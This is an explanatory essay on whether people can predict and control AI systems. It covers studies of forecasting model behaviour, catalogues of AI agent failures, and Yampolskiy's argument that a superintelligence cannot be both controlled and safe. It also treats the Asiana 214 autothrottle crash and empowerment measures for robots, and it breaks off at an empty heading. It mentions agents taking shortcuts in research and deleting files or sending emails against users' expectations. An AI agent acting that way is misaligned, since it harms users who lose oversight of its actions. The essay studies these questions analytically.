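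Hong and Roth also gave their task to two language models. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 31 points and the stronger model's by about 15, compared with 2 for the volunteers. But the models had more room to improve, because on questions with extra facts, before any explanation, the weaker model got 41% right and the stronger one 63%, while the volunteers got 76% on a smaller set. The models could also decline to guess, so part of their gain may come from guessing more often. On questions answered by both the AI and human predictors, their predictions agreed only about 60% of the time, when coin flips would agree half the time. An AI predictor's score is therefore weak evidence of how a person would do on this task.

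In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) set a harder test, using surprising behaviour that they found mostly in real conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, had to explain a short piece of code with a function that produced random numbers. It misstated the range of the numbers in 26 of 30 attempts because the names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min", misled it. When the researchers changed the names to "a" and "b", which made no difference to what the code did, the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

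The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a record of each conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. They then let it use three tools that read the model's internal activity while it processes text. None of the tools improved the predictions, whether Claude, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made them. The tools nearly always detected both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but they almost never identified one as the cause of the other.

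The researchers also excluded behaviour they didn't expect anyone to foresee, such as a model renaming a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna after a trivial change in wording. Even on the remaining behaviour, which had an identifiable cause, looking inside the model gave an AI predictor no advantage over reading the conversation.

Karvonen and colleagues had more success by training models to predict whether an edit would change their own answers. The models improved even on kinds of question not included in the training. But the researchers point out that anyone with access to a model can make the edit and see what happens. A chess player can take the same shortcut by running a copy of an engine. Running the system to see what it does works well for a question about code, but much less well when the system has already sent an email or deleted a file.

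### Foreseeing the failures of agents

Foresight is more valuable with AI agents, which take actions on a user's behalf, because the user may first learn of a mistake from its consequences. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 documented incidents into 12 kinds of failure. It finds that what users can know, see, stop and undo depends on how the agent is set up as well as on the model. Someone who has learned how a model behaves in a chat window may therefore be unprepared for the same model with access to their files. Giving the agent less autonomy changed the form of the failures and how far the damage spread, but it did not eliminate any of the 12 kinds. A collection of incidents can't show how often people foresee failures, because it leaves out the times when an agent did what its user expected.

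*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) asks users about five types of AI agent failure. It defines a failure as an agent violating a user's expectations, so each one is also a failure of anticipation. Participants read a description of each type and say whether they have experienced it. Those who haven't say whether they can imagine it happening in their work or don't think it would. Participants who don't think it would happen may have a blind spot, but the answers of those who can imagine it are harder to interpret, because people can find a failure easy to imagine once it has been described, even if they had never thought of it before.

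Forecasts made in advance avoid this problem. Before the experiments in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), twelve of the coauthors estimated how likely an agent was to produce a research paper of a given quality. They also predicted the likely causes of failure and whether the agent would take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would not. They knew in detail how the agent was set up but not which research questions it would get. The paper covers only two case studies, though, and two outcomes can't show whether a forecast of, say, 30% was a good one. Judging that would take many runs and a way of scoring the forecasts.

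### Predictability as a research aim

Zhou's co-author José Hernández-Orallo and other researchers propose in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that predictability should be a goal of AI development. They focus on predicting whether a result will be valid, meaning good enough for its purpose, rather than exactly what the system will produce. They want a reliable way to forecast validity without having to simulate the system. In the airport example, this would mean forecasting whether the car will arrive, without forecasting its turns.

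One way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, counting a valid result as 1 and an invalid one as 0. Lower scores are better. If a system's results are valid 70% of the time and someone always forecasts 0.7, they can expect a score of

$$0.7\,(0.7-1)^2 + 0.3\,(0.7-0)^2 = 0.21$$

If the failures are truly random, nobody can do better than this, even with unlimited computing power. But suppose the system succeeds on 95% of one kind of job and 45% of another, and the two kinds are equally common. It still succeeds 70% of the time overall, but a forecaster who can tell the jobs apart can predict it more accurately, with an expected score of about 0.15.

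Predictability can't be the only goal, because a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. The proposal is therefore to seek the best available balance between predictability and valid results. It also includes judging systems by their accuracy on the jobs that remain after users reject those forecast to fail. In the example, a user who rejects the harder jobs gets valid results 95% of the time on the rest, but has to do half of the work another way. A user who has to accept every result still gets valid ones only about 70% of the time, however well they can predict which will be valid.

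## Control, and whether it requires prediction

A user who can choose not to give an AI system a job has a little control over it. Without that control, a forecast that the system will fail would be no use to them. So prediction is often useful only when the user has some control. Whether control requires prediction is less obvious and depends on what control involves.

### Setting goals and reaching them

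For Chin and colleagues, being in control means setting realistic goals and reliably reaching them. Things that would happen anyway, like the sunrise, don't count. A lottery winner reaches a goal without being in control of it, because nobody can win reliably without cheating. The reliability required depends on the goal. An engineer may want a computer to run 95% of the time, while a traveller may want to arrive unless something extraordinary happens.

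On one view, control has four requirements, which a delivery company can illustrate. The company must be able to set goals and change them. If bad weather closes a road, it has to reroute the parcels, delay them or cancel the delivery. It also needs a working *control loop*, in which it senses what is happening, decides what to do, acts, and then senses what its action changed.

The company also needs *requisite variety*, which means enough different responses to cope with whatever disturbs the plan. The term comes from W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things). A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks requisite variety, and even a powerful heater lacks it if its thermostat reads the temperature only once a year. Chin and colleagues separate what a system *can* do from what it *will* do. A powerful heater doesn't help in a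 blizzard if someone has set it never to run at full power.

Finally, the goals of the company and its drivers have to be compatible where their work overlaps, which the paper calls *goal alignment*. It matters to the company if a driver would rather finish early than deliver every parcel, but not if the driver wants to learn the guitar after work. Strict rules can prevent drivers from finishing early, but they also leave them with fewer ways to respond when something unexpected happens, so alignment can reduce variety.

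Most writing on AI and "loss of control" is about people failing to constrain an AI system. Chin and colleagues ask instead whether people can still get what they care about, such as a reliable supply of food. This doesn't always require controlling every part of a system. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without controlling each sheep. People can also lose control over outcomes without any AI system gaining it. If users swamp the courts with fake evidence made by AI, judges may be unable to establish the facts, even though every program did what its user asked.

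Chin and colleagues define $f(g,s)$ as a yes-or-no measure of whether a person can reliably reach goal $g$ with system $s$. A person is in control in general if they only choose goals and systems for which the answer is yes. Taken literally, this means a rejected tenant who gives up on renting a flat and aims for a friend's sofa would be back in control. The paper's narrower notion, being in control of a *particular* goal, avoids this problem by holding $g$ fixed. The tenant controls the goal of renting a flat only if they can reliably reach it with some system available to them. This notion is better for judging whether someone has lost power, because abandoning a goal doesn't count as controlling it.

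### Grades of control over a system

Control over a system also comes in degrees. A passenger in a self-driving taxi might have any of the following powers, each of which requires a different kind of prediction.

| Power | In the taxi | What the passenger needs to foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | Naming the destination | Whether the taxi will get there |
| Steering | Asking for the coast road | How the change will affect the journey |
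| Vetoing | Rejecting a route before the taxi takes it | What that route would be like |
| Stopping | Pressing a stop button | Whether stopping here is better than going on |
| Leaving | Getting out and taking a train | Whether the train would be better |

These powers don't form a strict hierarchy, since a passenger may be able to stop the taxi without being able to steer it. A passenger who chooses the destination needs to know the least about the taxi's behaviour, because they only have to trust it to get there. A veto requires the passenger to judge each proposal. The chess player from earlier can reject any move the engine suggests, but often can't tell whether they should. Leaving the taxi barely counts as control over it, but can still protect the passenger's control over the outcome if they have another way to reach the destination, such as a train.

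The effect of a command also depends on how the system interprets it. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) compares what a self-driving car might do when its passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under *explicit* control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under *implicit* control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder. Under *aligned* control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under *delegated* control, the car doesn't wait for a command and takes the passenger to the gym because it calculates that a workout would do them good. Yampolskiy also considers merging the human and the AI into one entity, but expects the human part to become a bottleneck and eventually drop out.

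As the car interprets more, the passenger has to predict less about the road but more about the car. A passenger with explicit control knows exactly what the car will do, but has to notice the truck behind them. With aligned control, the car deals with the truck, but the passenger has to predict what the car will think they want. The car could guess wrong, for example by waiting for the next rest stop when the passenger has just smelled smoke and wants to stop immediately.

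Yampolskiy concludes that no arrangement gives people both control and safety. If people stay in charge, they can give contradictory or malicious orders, and if they put the AI in charge, they lose control. The argument is about the worst case, a superintelligent system that keeps improving itself, and Yampolskiy grants that a program for noughts and crosses is fully controllable. For systems in between, people can keep some powers and hand over others. A self-driving taxi, for example, can choose its own route and still stop when someone presses a button. This example doesn't refute Yampolskiy's view that shut-off mechanisms are at best a temporary measure for superintelligence.

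### What the good regulator theorem proves

Prediction is part of the control loop that Chin and colleagues describe, though it isn't one of their four requirements. They argue that whoever makes the decisions needs a good model of the environment to work out what their actions will do. In support, they cite a theorem from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), which is probably the best-known argument that control requires something like prediction.

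A regulator, in this theorem, is anything that responds to the state of a system so as to keep the outcome steady. Conant and Ashby measure steadiness by entropy,

$$H(Z) = -\sum_k p(z_k)\,\log_2 p(z_k)$$

where $p(z_k)$ is the probability of outcome $z_k$. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same, and a regulator is optimal if no other could make it lower. They prove that the *simplest* optimal regulator follows a fixed mapping $h: S \to R$, which pairs each state of the system with one response.

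An invented example shows how the proof works. Without regulation, a room would be at 10, 20 or 30°C, each on a third of days. The regulator can warm it by 10 degrees, cool it by 10 or do nothing. If it warms the room on cold days, cools it on hot days and does nothing on mild ones, the room is always at 20°C and the entropy is zero. If it instead tosses a coin on mild days to decide whether to turn on the heating, the room is at 30°C on one day in six and the entropy rises to about 0.65 bits. Whenever a regulator mixes two responses that lead to different outcomes from the same state, shifting the odds towards the outcome that is more likely overall reduces the entropy, so an optimal regulator never does this. It could mix two responses that lead to the *same* outcome, such as doing nothing and running a fan that doesn't change the temperature, but a designer could drop one of them without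 changing the entropy, which leaves one response per state.

Conant and Ashby call this mapping a model because the regulator's actions mirror the states of the system. They acknowledge that a regulator that isn't a model can be just as successful, but it will be needlessly complicated, like the one that tosses a coin over the fan. They also measure success only by how steady the result is, so a stronger heating system that held the room at 45°C every day would get a perfect score.

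For the question of prediction, the more important limit is that a model can be very simple under the theorem. In the example, it is a list of three responses. The list doesn't forecast tomorrow's weather, and nobody could use it to work out what would happen if the heating ran on a hot day. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) makes a similar point while arguing against a use of the theorem in debates about machine consciousness. A thermostat contains a model of the room's temperature in the relevant sense, but the theorem doesn't require that model to predict anything. The thermostat is therefore consistent with the theorem, and it shows that control doesn't always require forecasting. This theorem doesn't prove Chin and colleagues' claim that decision-makers need to know what their actions will do, though they may be right.

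In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues point out that researchers in artificial life have built many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. To account for these, they prove a different theorem from Conant and Ashby's. They count an agent as a good regulator if, from at least one starting point, it and its environment stay within a set of acceptable states indefinitely. An observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment that it updates consistently as it receives new information, but these beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop, for example, qualifies with a single belief that never changes, whereas a detective who rules out suspects one by one has nontrivial beliefs. Conant and Ashby thought their theorem meant that designers must build models, but Virgo and colleagues don't think theirs does.

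Control theory has a stricter result, the "internal model principle". As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises it, a perfect controller must contain a copy of the process it is regulating against. For example, a heating controller could completely cancel out the effect of the daily rise and fall in outdoor temperature only if it had an internal process that rose and fell in the same way. Having such a process is much closer to prediction. But the principle applies to perfect regulation, which home heating doesn't need, since few people mind a living room that is half a degree too cold.

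### How far feedback can replace foresight

A thermostat works by feedback, correcting errors after they occur. Conant and Ashby call this *error-controlled* regulation and contrast it with *cause-controlled* regulation, which responds to whatever is about to produce the error. In their example, a cow's brain has a centre that generates heat, but only after the blood has cooled. If someone blows ice-cold air at the cow, its blood gets *warmer* without cooling first, because nerves in its skin detect the cold and the body starts to compensate. The slower response to cooled blood is only a reserve. Conant and Ashby consider feedback "demonstrably inferior" because some error must always remain.

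Inferior regulation may still be good enough. Feedback also needs very little knowledge, but somebody has to know which way the control works. If an electrician wires a thermostat backwards, so that the heating comes on when the room is too warm, the loop makes every error worse. People can learn the direction by trying the control, as they do with an unfamiliar shower, so they don't need to know even that in advance. This becomes a problem when trying is slow or dangerous.

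A rough rule combines these two problems. Suppose an error grows at speed $v$, the person's correction takes effect after a delay $\tau$, and the error causes lasting harm once it reaches size $m$. Feedback alone is enough if

$$v\tau < m.$$

Suppose a greenhouse is at 10°C and its plants die below 4°C, so that $m$ is 6 degrees. A cold front arrives and the temperature falls by 3 degrees an hour. A gardener who checks every hour and needs half an hour to get a heater going will have it running before the temperature has fallen by more than 4.5 degrees, and doesn't need a forecast. One who sleeps until morning will lose the plants, unless they saw a forecast and turned on the heater before going to bed.

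Real errors rarely grow at a constant speed, but the rule shows what can substitute for foresight. A frost alarm shortens the delay before someone responds, better insulation slows the error's growth, and hardier plants can tolerate a larger error. If an AI agent deletes a file, the user can restore it from a backup, so the deletion is a nuisance rather than a lasting harm. But if the agent sends a confidential email to the wrong person, the harm is immediate and no feedback is fast enough to prevent it. The user has to foresee the mistake or have a chance to veto the email before it is sent.

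### Asiana flight 214

On July 6, 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall while landing at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. The aircraft had an autothrottle, which moves the engine thrust levers to hold a chosen speed. The pilots could override it at any time by moving the levers themselves. The US National Transportation Safety Board wrote in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) that the pilot flying had a "faulty mental model" of what the autothrottle would do.

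The aircraft was too high on its approach, and the pilot selected an autopilot mode called "flight level change" to descend faster. But the crew had set the target altitude to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, and the aircraft was already at about 1,550, so the automation began a climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode called "hold", in which it doesn't move the levers or control the speed. A display in front of each pilot showed the change, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed.

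The pilot believed that the autothrottle would always keep the selected speed while it was on, and would take over again after an override. Albright's *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214* reproduces a passage of the full report showing that others at the airline had similar trouble. Investigators asked four of Asiana's 777 instructors what the autothrottle would do after a pilot pulled back the levers in much the same situation. Two knew that it would go into hold, one gave the wrong mode and one didn't know, so half of this very small group of experts failed what was in effect a forward simulation test.

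Boeing had added the hold mode to give pilots more control, as the NTSB investigator Roger Cox explains in *Automation exceptions and flight path management*. Pilots of the 777 could adjust the thrust briefly by moving the levers, without first disengaging the autothrottle as they had to on older models. This made the system harder to predict, and Boeing's manual did not describe the exception clearly.

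After the speed fell below the 137 knots that the crew had selected, it dropped by about a knot a second for 28 seconds, to 109 knots, before anyone pushed the thrust levers forward. The engines were idling and needed several seconds to build up power. Tests showed that the aircraft would probably have cleared the ground if the crew had started to climb away 11 seconds before the impact, but they started about 7 seconds before it. In those last seconds, the pilots had full control over the levers but could no longer prevent the crash.

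A crew that mispredicted the autothrottle in the same way could still have landed safely by watching the speed. It was a clear day, lights beside the runway showed that the aircraft was too low, and the airspeed was on the instrument panel. Cox argues that the crew should have corrected the flight path first, whatever the reason the autothrottle wasn't working, and that pushing the levers at 500 feet would have led to a safe landing.

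But wrong predictions can also stop people from watching. The NTSB listed "expectancy" among the reasons for the crew's poor monitoring, alongside workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. A pilot who is sure that a machine will hold the speed has less reason to check it. The misunderstanding that led the pilot to switch off automatic speed control unintentionally therefore also weakened the feedback that could have corrected the mistake. It also kept the crew from seeing that they could have restored automatic speed control by turning off both pilots' flight directors (displays that guide the steering) at the same time, and they turned off only one.

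How much poor prediction contributed to the crash is disputed. The NTSB's probable cause also includes the badly managed descent and the late decision to climb away. The Los Angeles Times' *Asiana faults automatic throttles in doomed flight* (2014) reports that, before the NTSB's report came out, Asiana had blamed both its pilots and the throttles, while Boeing blamed only the pilots. In Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash*, Cox said that the thrust would probably have increased 20 seconds before the impact if the autothrottle's low-speed protection had worked in hold. That might have prevented the accident without teaching the pilots anything, because the machine would have done roughly what they already expected.

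The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) asked for both better training on the autothrottle's modes and guidance to help manufacturers make such systems more intuitive. The problem wasn't new. *Understanding Autoflight* quotes a 1996 report by a US Federal Aviation Administration team that often heard about automation "surprises". The NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System's *CALLBACK* describes a "What is it doing now?" syndrome that many pilots have experienced. These accounts don't show how often a surprise leads to harm, and a pilot with enough height and time can usually take over and work out the reason later.

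### What a timetable lets a passenger control

The Asiana pilots could control a system that they misjudged, whereas the rail passenger knows when the 8:14 will leave but can't make it leave at any other time. In Chin and colleagues' notation, if $g$ is "the train leaves at 8:20", then $f(g,s)$ is no for every system $s$ that the passenger has. If $g$ is "I get to work by nine", the answer can be yes, using an alarm clock, a walk to the station and a train that someone else runs. That outcome still depends on the passenger getting up in time.

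Suppose that trains run once an hour, the journey takes 30 minutes, and the passenger has to be at an office in the destination station by nine. Someone who knows this but not the departure times needs to be on the platform by 7:30 to be certain of arriving on time, because they might just have missed a train. Someone with the timetable can turn up at 8:10. Both have control over arriving on time, but the person without the timetable has to be on the platform 40 minutes earlier. Spare time can therefore replace a prediction, just as thicker insulation can in the greenhouse.

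A timetable gives passengers no control over the railway, but it helps them because they can read it early enough to adjust when they leave home. A loan applicant who knows that the only lender in reach will refuse them can predict the system just as well, but can't change anything that would get them the loan.

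## Measuring empowerment in bits

One way to compare the rail passenger with the loan applicant is to ask how much each person's actions change what they later observe. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, proposed measuring this with information theory, the mathematics of sending messages. They treat a person's surroundings as a communication channel, where the person's actions go in at one end and their later observations come out at the other. Empowerment, measured in bits, is the most information the person could send to themselves through this channel.

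The researchers wanted a single quantity that underlies many of the things living creatures seek. A bacterium does better with more sugar, a chimpanzee with higher status and a person with more money, and each gains options. In *Empowerment*, an introduction to the measure, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open.

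### Variety minus unpredictability

The measure is built from entropy, which Conant and Ashby used to express how steady a regulator keeps an outcome. The entropy $H(S)$ of an observation $S$ is the uncertainty about it before anyone sees it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. Eight equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 3 bits, because identifying one of them takes three yes-or-no questions.

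*Conditional* entropy, $H(S \mid A)$, is the average uncertainty that remains about the observation $S$ once someone knows which action $A$ the person took. Empowerment in bits is the largest possible difference between the two:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} \big[ H(S) - H(S \mid A) \big]$$

The difference in brackets is called the *mutual information* between actions and observations. To find the maximum, one considers every way of mixing the available actions, including ones the person would never choose. The result describes what the person could do, so a stop button counts even if they never press it.

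A person scores highly if they can produce many different outcomes, which raises $H(S)$, and if each action has a predictable effect, which keeps $H(S \mid A)$ low. Some simple devices show how the two combine:

| Device | $H(S)$ | $H(S \mid A)$ | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reliable two-way switch | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A switch that does the opposite one time in ten | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
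| A reliable dial with eight settings | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| An eight-setting dial with random effects | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A switch connected to nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the faulty switch, the formula for entropy gives a remaining uncertainty of

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47.$$

A switch that works 90% of the time loses almost half its score because the score measures how much information gets through per flip, not how often the switch works. Someone who used the lamp to signal a long series of yes-or-no answers with hardly any errors would need almost two flips per answer. A switch that always did the opposite would score a full bit, because its user could predict its effect perfectly.

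The random dial produces the most variety, but the person has no influence over which result they get. The disconnected switch is perfectly predictable, but it gives them no influence either. The same is true of a railway timetable. The 8:14 train leaves at 8:14 whatever the passenger does, so they have 0 bits of empowerment over its departure. Being able to predict a system therefore doesn't empower a person by itself. They must be able to predict the effects of their own actions, and different actions must have different effects.

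When every action has a definite result, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of results the person can tell apart. Salge and colleagues describe a maze on a square grid in which an agent can step in four directions or stay put. In the open, it can reach five squares in one move, for a score of $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits. At the end of a dead-end corridor, it can only stay or go back, for a score of 1 bit. With two moves in the open, it has 25 possible sequences of actions but can end up on only 13 squares, for a score of $\log_2 13 \approx 3.7$ bits. Sequences that end on the same square, such as north then east and east then north, count as one option.

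The person also has to be able to perceive the result. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any effect of this, directly or indirectly, it adds nothing to the patient's score. Their later paper *Keep Your Options Open* (2008) describes the measure as covering the options "available and visible" to an organism. This is stricter than the ordinary idea of power. When credit scores were secret, Americans could raise theirs by paying their bills, and this may have helped them get a loan, but they had 0 bits of empowerment over the score because they never saw it.

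### What knowledge adds

Suppose a room has two lamps and two unlabelled buttons, and each button lights a different lamp. The physical channel from buttons to lamps carries 1 bit. But a newcomer who wants to light the left lamp will succeed only half the time, because they don't know which button to press.

Salge and colleagues distinguish an agent's actual empowerment, which depends on its body and surroundings, from the estimate it makes using its own model of the world. As far as the newcomer knows, each button is equally likely to light either lamp, so their estimate is 0 bits. If they find a label that is right nine times out of ten, the estimate rises to 0.53 bits, the same as for the faulty switch. Salge and Polani (2017) observe in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* that uncertainty lowers an agent's calculated empowerment in the same way whether it comes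 from noise in the world or from a poor model.

The difference matters to someone trying to help the newcomer, because practice can solve the newcomer's problem but can't improve the faulty switch. After one press, the newcomer knows how the buttons work and can use the full bit.

The physical channel also carries 1 bit if the labels are the wrong way round, but a newcomer who trusts them will light the wrong lamp every time. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) cites a similar observation, that shuffling what the keys on a keyboard or other controls do leaves the information between commands and results unchanged. The paper also proves a related result about how much an observer can learn about a person's goal from the outcome. In its example, a person has two possible goals and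 an interface that delivers the intended one 90% of the time, and an observer learns 0.9 bits. If someone rewires the interface so that pursuing either goal can only deliver the other, the observer still learns 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want.

A high score for the physical channel shows only that a person *could* control the outcome if they knew how. The Asiana pilots, for example, had levers that would have saved the aircraft, but they were wrong about when they needed to use them.

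Knowing about things that nobody can control can also empower people. Suppose rain and sun are equally likely, and a person has to decide in the morning whether to take an umbrella. They are suitably equipped if they take it and it rains, or leave it at home and the sun shines. Without a forecast, either choice is suitable half the time, so the person has 0 bits of control over being suitably equipped. With a perfect forecast, they can ensure that they are suitably equipped or that they aren't, so they have 1 bit of control, even though the forecast changes neither the weather nor what they can carry.

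The general version of this appears in the original 2005 paper, where Klyubin and colleagues point out that knowing the state of a channel can increase how much a person can send through it. If $r$ is the state of the world, such as rain or sun, a person who knows the state can expect

$$\mathfrak{E}(R) = \sum_r p(r)\,\mathfrak{E}(r),$$

the average of the scores in each state. This is never lower than the score of someone who doesn't know the state, and someone with partial knowledge falls in between. A forecast that is right 90% of the time, for example, would give the person with the umbrella 0.53 bits.

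A forecast adds bits only if there is an action whose effect depends on what it predicts. A person with no umbrella has 0 bits with or without a forecast. The number of bits also depends on which outcomes are counted. If an outcome is the weather together with whether the person is carrying an umbrella, there are four possible outcomes, and choosing whether to carry one gives the person 1 bit even without a forecast, so a forecast adds nothing. The forecast adds bits only if someone decides that what matters is being suitably equipped for the weather, which brings in a goal that the measure was supposed to do without.

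Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* that a person can gain bits of empowerment either by learning how the world works or by changing it. An engineer who connects a pedal to a car's engine creates a new way to control the car, and a learner who finds out what the pedal does becomes able to use it. The researchers also tested how children and adults choose ways of intervening on a machine.

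### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that empowerment in bits has no clear interpretation in terms of reaching goals, which they consider a key part of power. Their alternative starts with a list of goals that a person might have. For each goal $g$, it uses the probability $C_g$ that the person would reach it if they tried, reduced somewhat for goals that take longer. The person's power is

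$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

where the exponent $\zeta$ (zeta) is greater than 1. Someone who can choose any one of $k$ goals and be certain of reaching it has a power of $\log_2 k$, as under the older measure. But the probabilities come from a model of how people actually behave, so ignorance and mistakes lower the score even when the physical channel is perfect.

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from a set of axioms. The exponent must be greater than 1 because of their "reliability preference", which holds that shifting some chance of success from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one makes a person more powerful. Suppose someone has a 60% chance of reaching one goal if they try and a 40% chance of reaching another. Changing these to 70% and 30% keeps their total the same but, with an exponent of 2, raises the sum in the formula from 0.52 to 0.58.

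The effect is easiest to see with two people who have two buttons each. One person's buttons reliably produce outcomes A and B. Each of the other person's buttons tosses a fair coin, so that one produces A or B and the other produces C or D. The older measure gives both people 1 bit:

$$1 - 0 = 1 \qquad\qquad 2 - 1 = 1$$

The coin tosses double the entropy of the outcomes, and their unpredictability cancels out the gain. With an exponent of 2 and no discount for delay, Heitzig and Potham's measure instead gives

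$$\log_2(1^2 + 1^2) = 1 \qquad\qquad \log_2\!\big(4 \times (\tfrac{1}{2})^2\big) = 0.$$

A result that they prove about one-off choices helps to explain the exponent. If a person is fully rational and their possible goals are the individual outcomes, their power is at least

$$\max_{p(a)} \big[ H(S) - \zeta\, H(S \mid A) \big].$$

The exponent therefore acts as a weight on unpredictability. When it is 1, this expression equals empowerment in bits. When it is 2, the expression subtracts the unpredictability of the person's actions twice.

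| Situation | Empowerment in bits | Goal-based power, exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A choice between two certain outcomes | 1 | 1 |
| A switch that does the opposite one time in ten | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| A choice between two coin tosses over four outcomes | 1 | 0 |
| One certain outcome, whatever the person does | 0 | 0 |
| Two equally likely outcomes, whatever the person does | 0 | −1 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to the dispute between predictability and control. The person has no control in either row, so empowerment in bits gives both the same score, but Heitzig and Potham's measure scores the person whose outcome is certain one bit higher. By the newer measure, but not the older one, a passenger is better off with a train that always leaves at 8:14 than with one that leaves at random. The umbrella also counts for more on the newer measure. If the two possible goals are being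 suitably and unsuitably equipped, a perfect forecast raises the person's power from −1 to 1.

These numbers depend heavily on the exponent. The axioms require only that it be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham recommend 2 partly for reasons of symmetry. They interpret the last row as a case where nature has all the power, so they want its score to be as far below zero as the score of a person with complete control over the same outcomes would be above zero. But with an exponent of 2, the person choosing between two coin tosses scores no higher than someone with no choice at all, which is hard to accept. With an exponent of 1.5, they would have half a bit.

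The reliability preference is also open to question. Suppose a person is equally likely to want outcome A, B, C or D. With the reliable buttons, they can get what they want half the time, when it's A or B. With the coin tosses, they can always press a button that has a 50% chance of producing it, so they also succeed half the time. The advantage of the reliable buttons is that the person knows beforehand whether they will succeed, and can make other plans if they won't. That may well be a form of power, but the measure includes it by assumption, so a calculation with this formula can't be evidence that predictability empowers people.

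The two measures often rank situations similarly. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 situations, and ranked the situations by empowerment in bits and by a score based on goal-based power, with an exponent of 1. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. But the researchers say these environments favour agreement because every outcome was a possible goal.

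### Robots that preserve people's options

Salge and Polani propose that robots use empowerment, measured in bits, to decide how to behave around people. They present this as an alternative to the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws, under which a robot must not harm people, must obey them and must protect itself. A robot following those laws would have to understand words like "harm", whose meaning even lawyers dispute. But it could calculate a person's empowerment with only a model of what the person can do and perceive, though building that model is difficult too.

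In one simulation, a laser blocks a person's way but can't damage the robot. The person's empowerment score is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because they can then walk past. It is low when the robot stands right next to them and gets in their way. The robot was given no separate rules about the danger of lasers or about polite distance.

An unpredictable robot can lower a person's empowerment score without blocking any of their actions. Salge and Polani describe this as injecting noise between what the person does and what they perceive. A carpenter who can reach for any of four tools has 2 bits of empowerment. If a robot keeps rearranging the tools at random, the carpenter may still end up with any of the four but can't choose which, and the score falls to 0. A robot that aimed to keep the score high would leave the tools where they were.

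The robot could also try to increase how much a person's actions influence what the *robot* perceives, which Salge and Polani call "transfer empowerment". It can do this by reacting consistently, for instance by moving in the same direction as the person whenever it can see them. The person can then learn how the robot reacts and direct it with gestures. The calculation doesn't depend on which reaction goes with which gesture, as long as the pairing stays the same. This control depends on predictability, because the person couldn't learn to direct a robot that responded differently each time.

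However, control over something shared is limited. In a simulation where the robot shuts down whenever someone comes near, the person gains influence over the robot's position exactly where the robot loses it. Salge and Polani prefer to increase people's influence over robots rather than the reverse, because a robot acting to increase its influence over a person might take control away from them.

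These are small computer simulations, and they don't test whether people feel or become more capable. As the room with two lamps shows, a robot that calculates a person's score from its own information about what it will do can also overestimate what the person can use, because the robot's reactions might be perfectly regular and still baffle the person.

Heitzig and Potham try to close this gap by including people's beliefs about the robot in their model. They prove that, under certain conditions, a robot that maximises human power should commit in advance to what it will do, because people can then plan around it. An earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), assumes that people expect the worst of any action the robot hasn't ruled out. This gives the robot a reason to label its buttons correctly. A robot that maximised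 only empowerment in bits would have no reason to make commitments or label its buttons correctly, because its calculation doesn't depend on what people believe.

It would also offer people as many options as possible. Suppose someone choosing from a menu is ten times as likely to pick the option they want as any one of the others. With a hundred options, they get the right one only about 9% of the time, but the older measure still gives the menu 6.6 bits because it assumes the chooser makes no mistakes. On Heitzig and Potham's measure, with an exponent of 2, the best menu has nine options and scores 1.5. A menu of two options scores 0.7, and a menu of a hundred scores −0.2.

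*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies a related measure to AI assistants that suggest text. Under some assumptions, the method trains an assistant to write the parts where a person's own choice of words would have little effect on what follows. A language model estimates how predictable the person's next words are, because words that were almost certain can't carry much information. If a person has two ways to continue and picks one 95% of the time, their choice carries at most 0.29 bits. But this version of the measure depends on what the person is likely to do rather than everything they could do, so a stop button they almost never press counts for very little.

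### What the measures leave out

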